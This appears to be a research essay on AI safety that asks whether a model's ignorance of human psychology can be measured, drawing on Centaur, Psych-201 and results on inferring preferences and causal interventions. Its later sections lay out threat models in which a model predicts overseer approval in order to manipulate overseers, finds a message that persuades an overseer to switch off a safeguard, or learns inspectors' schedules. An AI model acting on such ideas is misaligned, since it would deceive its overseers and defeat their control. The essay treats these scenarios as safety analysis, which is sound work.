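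Oh and Gobet extended these tests to 27 experiments and removed the information in stages. They measured what share of the model's advantage over uniform guessing survived:

| What the model could read | Share of the advantage kept |
|---|---|
| Everything | 1.00 |
| No task instructions | 0.84 |
| Also no details of what participants saw or won | −0.12 |
| Past choices and a minimal instruction only | −0.26 |

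On average, the models relied heavily on what participants had seen and won. But a negative share means a model predicted worse than uniform guessing, as the overconfident predictor of choices did. The altered records didn't resemble anything in the fine-tuning data, and a model trained only on past choices might predict better from them. The test shows what these models used, but it doesn't measure how much information past choices contain.

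Other critics object to Centaur as a theory of the mind. In a commentary, Bowers and colleagues argue that its makers did not test it severely and that it behaves implausibly under simple experimental manipulations. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that the model's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which players must notice that the sorting rule has changed. Centaur made substantially more errors than people when it played, and it predicted people's choices less well than a model built for the test.

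Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, call Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. They point out that the same method would fit impossible data equally well, such as memories that become easier to recall over time. They also object that Centaur has 14 million times more model than data. They are comparing 70 billion weights of 16 bits with 10 million choices of at most 5 bits each, so the ratio in bits is about 22,000. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that hidden regularities in the dataset may explain part of the model's success.

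These objections are serious for psychologists, who want explanations, but they do little to support an ignorance claim. People's tendency to repeat a choice that was rewarded is a fact about people, and a system could exploit it without resembling a human mind. The more important criticism for safety is that some of the saved bits may describe the experiments rather than the participants.

The largest new test suggests that people testing a model can easily underestimate what it knows. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled Psych-201, a dataset of 25,906,599 responses from 208,021 participants. They compared base models with versions trained further to follow instructions, reason or process images. The further training nearly always made the models worse at predicting people. In the Qwen family, the average gap between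 base and instruction-following models grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though newer base models predicted people better than older ones.

The later versions also became less accurate, so overconfidence alone doesn't explain the gap, and correcting the temperature wouldn't remove it. An examiner who tested only the chat versions could conclude that newer models are losing their knowledge of people, even though the base models are gaining it. Fine-tuning can also improve predictions, as it did for Centaur, which predicted people's behavior better than its base model on new tasks in Psych-201.

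### Traces of people in puzzles and code

A model trained on ordinary text is unlikely to be ignorant of psychology, so a serious claim of ignorance would have to concern something like Hubinger's STEM AI. Its training problems would still come from people, a difficulty that Kumar and Garrabrant call "implicit human models" in *Thoughts on Human Models*. A transit network is for human passengers, so stating the design problem requires some information about them. Abstract puzzles carry information about their designers. In code, a confirmation prompt before a file is deleted is evidence that people press the wrong button. The order of exercises in a mathematics textbook shows what students find hard.

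Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that a system trained in a computer-generated virtual world would be much less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on human text and video. Algorithmic information theory supports this suggestion within limits. If a program generates all the training problems from random numbers, the problems can contain hardly any more information about people than the program does. But a 20-kilobyte generator is 160,000 bits long, over 50 times the length of the 3,000-bit law of choice, so the bound can't rule out knowledge of the law, although most of the program probably has nothing to do with people.

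Testing such a model is also awkward because it couldn't process the English records in Psych-101, and a high loss on them would show only that it hadn't learned English. The examiner would have to convert the choices into payoffs and probabilities, then train the model on some of them. Even then, the model might do fairly well without any knowledge of people, because anyone who understands probability can guess that most participants prefer a sure $60 to a coin toss for $50.

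### What people do and what they want

Even a perfect predictor of behaviour might not know what people want. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a version of this in 2018. They describe a person by a reward function R, which scores how much the person wants each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The resulting behaviour is a policy π, so that

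p(R) = π

An observer who knows a person's policy π completely still has to divide it into a planner p and a reward function R. Someone who always takes a sure $50 over a gamble may want money and dislike risk, or they may want to be poor and be very bad at achieving it.

The natural remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation, meaning the pair (p, R) with the lowest Kolmogorov complexity. Mindermann and Armstrong show that this fails, because some absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair can be:

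- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces π whatever the reward.
- The person is perfectly rational and wants only to do exactly what π prescribes.
- The person is perfectly irrational and wants to do anything except what π prescribes.

The proof starts from the fact that running p on R produces π, so no pair that fits the behaviour can be much simpler than π. A short program can also build each absurd pair from π, so none of them is much more complex than π. The result assumes a programming language in which operations such as picking the largest number or reversing a sign take little code.

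Mindermann and Armstrong also argue, though only as a conjecture, that the explanation most people would accept is considerably more complex. It would have to state, for example, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgements about which choices are mistakes vary between cultures, and even with the order of questions, so they conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" that behaviour alone can't supply.

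A model that predicts people's choices well could still know little about their preferences, but this gives developers only limited reassurance. Models trained on text have also been exposed to a great deal of writing about what people say they want and which choices they regret, so they may have learned the usual assumptions people make when inferring preferences from behaviour. A model also wouldn't need to know an overseer's true preferences to manipulate them, because their approval is itself behaviour that it could learn to predict.

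The theorem also exposes a problem with measuring knowledge of preferences in bits. If a pair (p, R) fits someone's behaviour, so does (−p, −R), in which the person wants the opposite and plans in the opposite way. A short program converts either pair into the other, so a system that stores −R is only a few bits short of complete information about R. This measure therefore gives almost the same score to a system that serves people's preferences and one that works against them, which fits Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about a reversed sign.

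### Watching people and influencing them

Predicting what people will do also differs from knowing how to change it. Suppose customers flattered by a salesperson buy more often. Flattery may persuade people to buy, or salespeople may flatter customers who already seem interested. Both explanations fit the sales records, but they imply different results if salespeople flattered everyone.

Emadi measured how large this difference can be. His main example can be pictured as a master switch, 100 relays and 100 lamps. Each relay copies the master switch, and each lamp lights only if the master switch and every relay wired to it are on. Someone who only watches sees everything on half the time and everything off the other half, whatever the wiring, so a short program can describe what they see. But if someone forces one relay off while the master switch is on, the lamps wired to it go dark and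 the others stay lit.

There are 10,000 possible connections between relays and lamps, so for almost any wiring, describing the effects of these interventions takes about 10,000 more bits. An observer's chance of guessing all the effects correctly is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, however long they watch. For m relays and m lamps, the gap is about m² bits.

Emadi chose this system to make the gap as large as possible, and it shrinks under ordinary assumptions. Observation leaves only a constant number of bits missing if the random influences on different variables are independent, every combination of states sometimes occurs, and the observer knows which variables directly affect which others. Hidden common causes can keep the gap from shrinking this far. In one of Emadi's examples, they leave one bit missing for every two variables, even when the observer knows the diagram of causes. Human behaviour has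 many hidden common causes, so we should expect some gap, but nobody has measured it.

Most models have learned about people from interventions as well as observation, so the gap between the two gives little support to a claim that a model is ignorant of human psychology. The Psych-101 dataset consists of interventions, because researchers decided what each participant saw. A model that predicts those participants' choices can also predict what happens when someone changes the payoffs. Novels, advice columns and sales manuals describe many attempts to influence people, along with the results. Models are more likely to lack knowledge of situations that are rare in such sources, such as how a particular safety team responds to a series of misleading reports.

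### A few bits can be enough

The number of bits a model saves is a poor measure of how dangerous its knowledge is. Suppose a developer tests two messages on randomly chosen people, and 55% comply after reading the first but only 45% after the second. Knowing these rates saves about 0.007 bits per record compared with giving compliance a probability of one half each time. Over 1,000 records the saving is about 7 bits, and chance alone typically shifts that total by about 5 bits. Yet if a million people received the first message, 100,000 more would comply than if they received the second.

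Choosing between the two messages takes only one bit of knowledge. If one message in 1,000 would persuade a particular overseer to switch off a safeguard, ten bits are enough to identify it. These amounts are far smaller than the uncertainty in any comparison of code lengths on ordinary text. As with the rare records involving threats, a tester would need a corpus of dangerous cases, and people have good ethical reasons not to collect one.

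A large saving can be fairly harmless. Centaur needs about 200,000 fewer bits than Llama to encode the data from the test participants in Psych-101, but much of that saving may come from tasks about gambling machines and invented categories of shapes. An examiner can't judge risk from the size of a saving without also asking what someone could do with the knowledge.

### Learning from the people it meets

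A model may start out ignorant and learn from its users. Let T be everything that a deployed system has seen since training, including its conversations. Then, apart from a small overhead,

K(x) − K(x|M,T) ≤ I(x:M) + K(T|M)

The left side is the information about the corpus x that the system's weights and records together contain. The bound holds because a program could first describe T with M's help and then use both to describe x. Replies from users add up as the judges' verdicts did during training. A single conversation adds little to T, but a million yes-or-no replies could add far more bits than it takes to state the law of choice.

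Deployment also removes some of the protection that comes from a model having only observed people. In Emadi's example, 100 well-chosen experiments reveal all the wiring. A system that talks to people intervenes every time it chooses its words, and it sees how they respond. If its weights stay fixed and it keeps no records between conversations, it can use only what the current user has told it. If developers later train it on its conversations or give it permanent memory, a pre-release test no longer covers what it knows.

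A user's profile appears to reveal much less than their behaviour. Binz and colleagues (2026) gave models details such as a participant's age, gender, nationality, education and clinical diagnoses. This changed the quality of the predictions by at most 0.02 standard deviations. To learn how a particular overseer behaves, a system would probably have to observe that overseer's decisions. Developers can limit how many of those decisions it sees, but they can't hide them all if they want it to respond to correction.

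### Whether ignorance is worth the lost oversight

That conflict was central to a 2021 conversation between Scott Garrabrant and Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher. The main argument for avoiding human models was again the risk of manipulation, while the main objection was that avoiding them would leave people unable to supervise how the system thinks. If developers train a system to satisfy human overseers, it will probably learn about them to do so.

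Garrabrant distinguished the risk that a system manipulates people from the risk that it learns harmful ways of thinking because nobody supervised it well enough. He thought both deserved some work, but that researchers had neglected the first far more. Shah considered it much less likely that any successful approach would involve very little modelling of people, so he wanted much more work on oversight. He still favoured directing AI towards physics and engineering instead of sales and marketing, though he thought this had little to do with technical research at the time.

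For general-purpose systems, the difficulty of measuring ignorance strengthens Shah's case. Giving up oversight is a definite loss, while the benefit depends on the system being ignorant, which developers may be unable to check. Partial ignorance may also be a bad compromise. Kumar and Garrabrant themselves suggest that developers should model people either very well or not at all, depending on whether modelling them is a good idea. A system with a crude model of its overseers might know enough to mislead them but too little to understand what they meant. Garrabrant's case is stronger for a system that solves well-defined technical problems, because its developers can often check the answers with a program instead of a human judge.

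### Why a technical domain is easier to fence off

A model could more plausibly be ignorant of a narrow technical domain than of human psychology, though its ignorance would still be hard to establish. For example, biologists can list the known proteins of one family of viruses, and the sequences are labeled in databases. Removing them from the training data leaves most of biology in place, so developers can train a useful model without them and compare it with an otherwise identical model trained on the unfiltered data. To do the same for psychology, they would have to discard nearly all human writing, and the two models would then differ in almost everything they knew.

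A control corpus is also easier to find for dangerous viruses than for psychology. An examiner can use text about harmless viruses as the comparison, since the format and much of the background science are the same. The geology text in the earlier example was only a rough control for psychology, because geologists are people who argue, explain and try to convince their readers.

After deployment, a model is also likely to get less information from its users about a technical domain than about psychology. Every conversation contains some psychology, but few users know how to make a pathogen, so ordinary conversations will seldom supply the missing steps. The main exception is a user who provides the relevant papers.

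Some parts of psychology resemble a technical domain in these respects. The habits of a particular safety team, the questions in an unpublished test and the schedule of its inspections are contingent facts that few documents mention. Developers can keep these facts out of the training data, and if the facts arise after training, the independence bound limits how much information the weights can contain about them. It is therefore much easier to support a claim that a model is ignorant of its inspectors' plans than a claim that it is ignorant of people in general.
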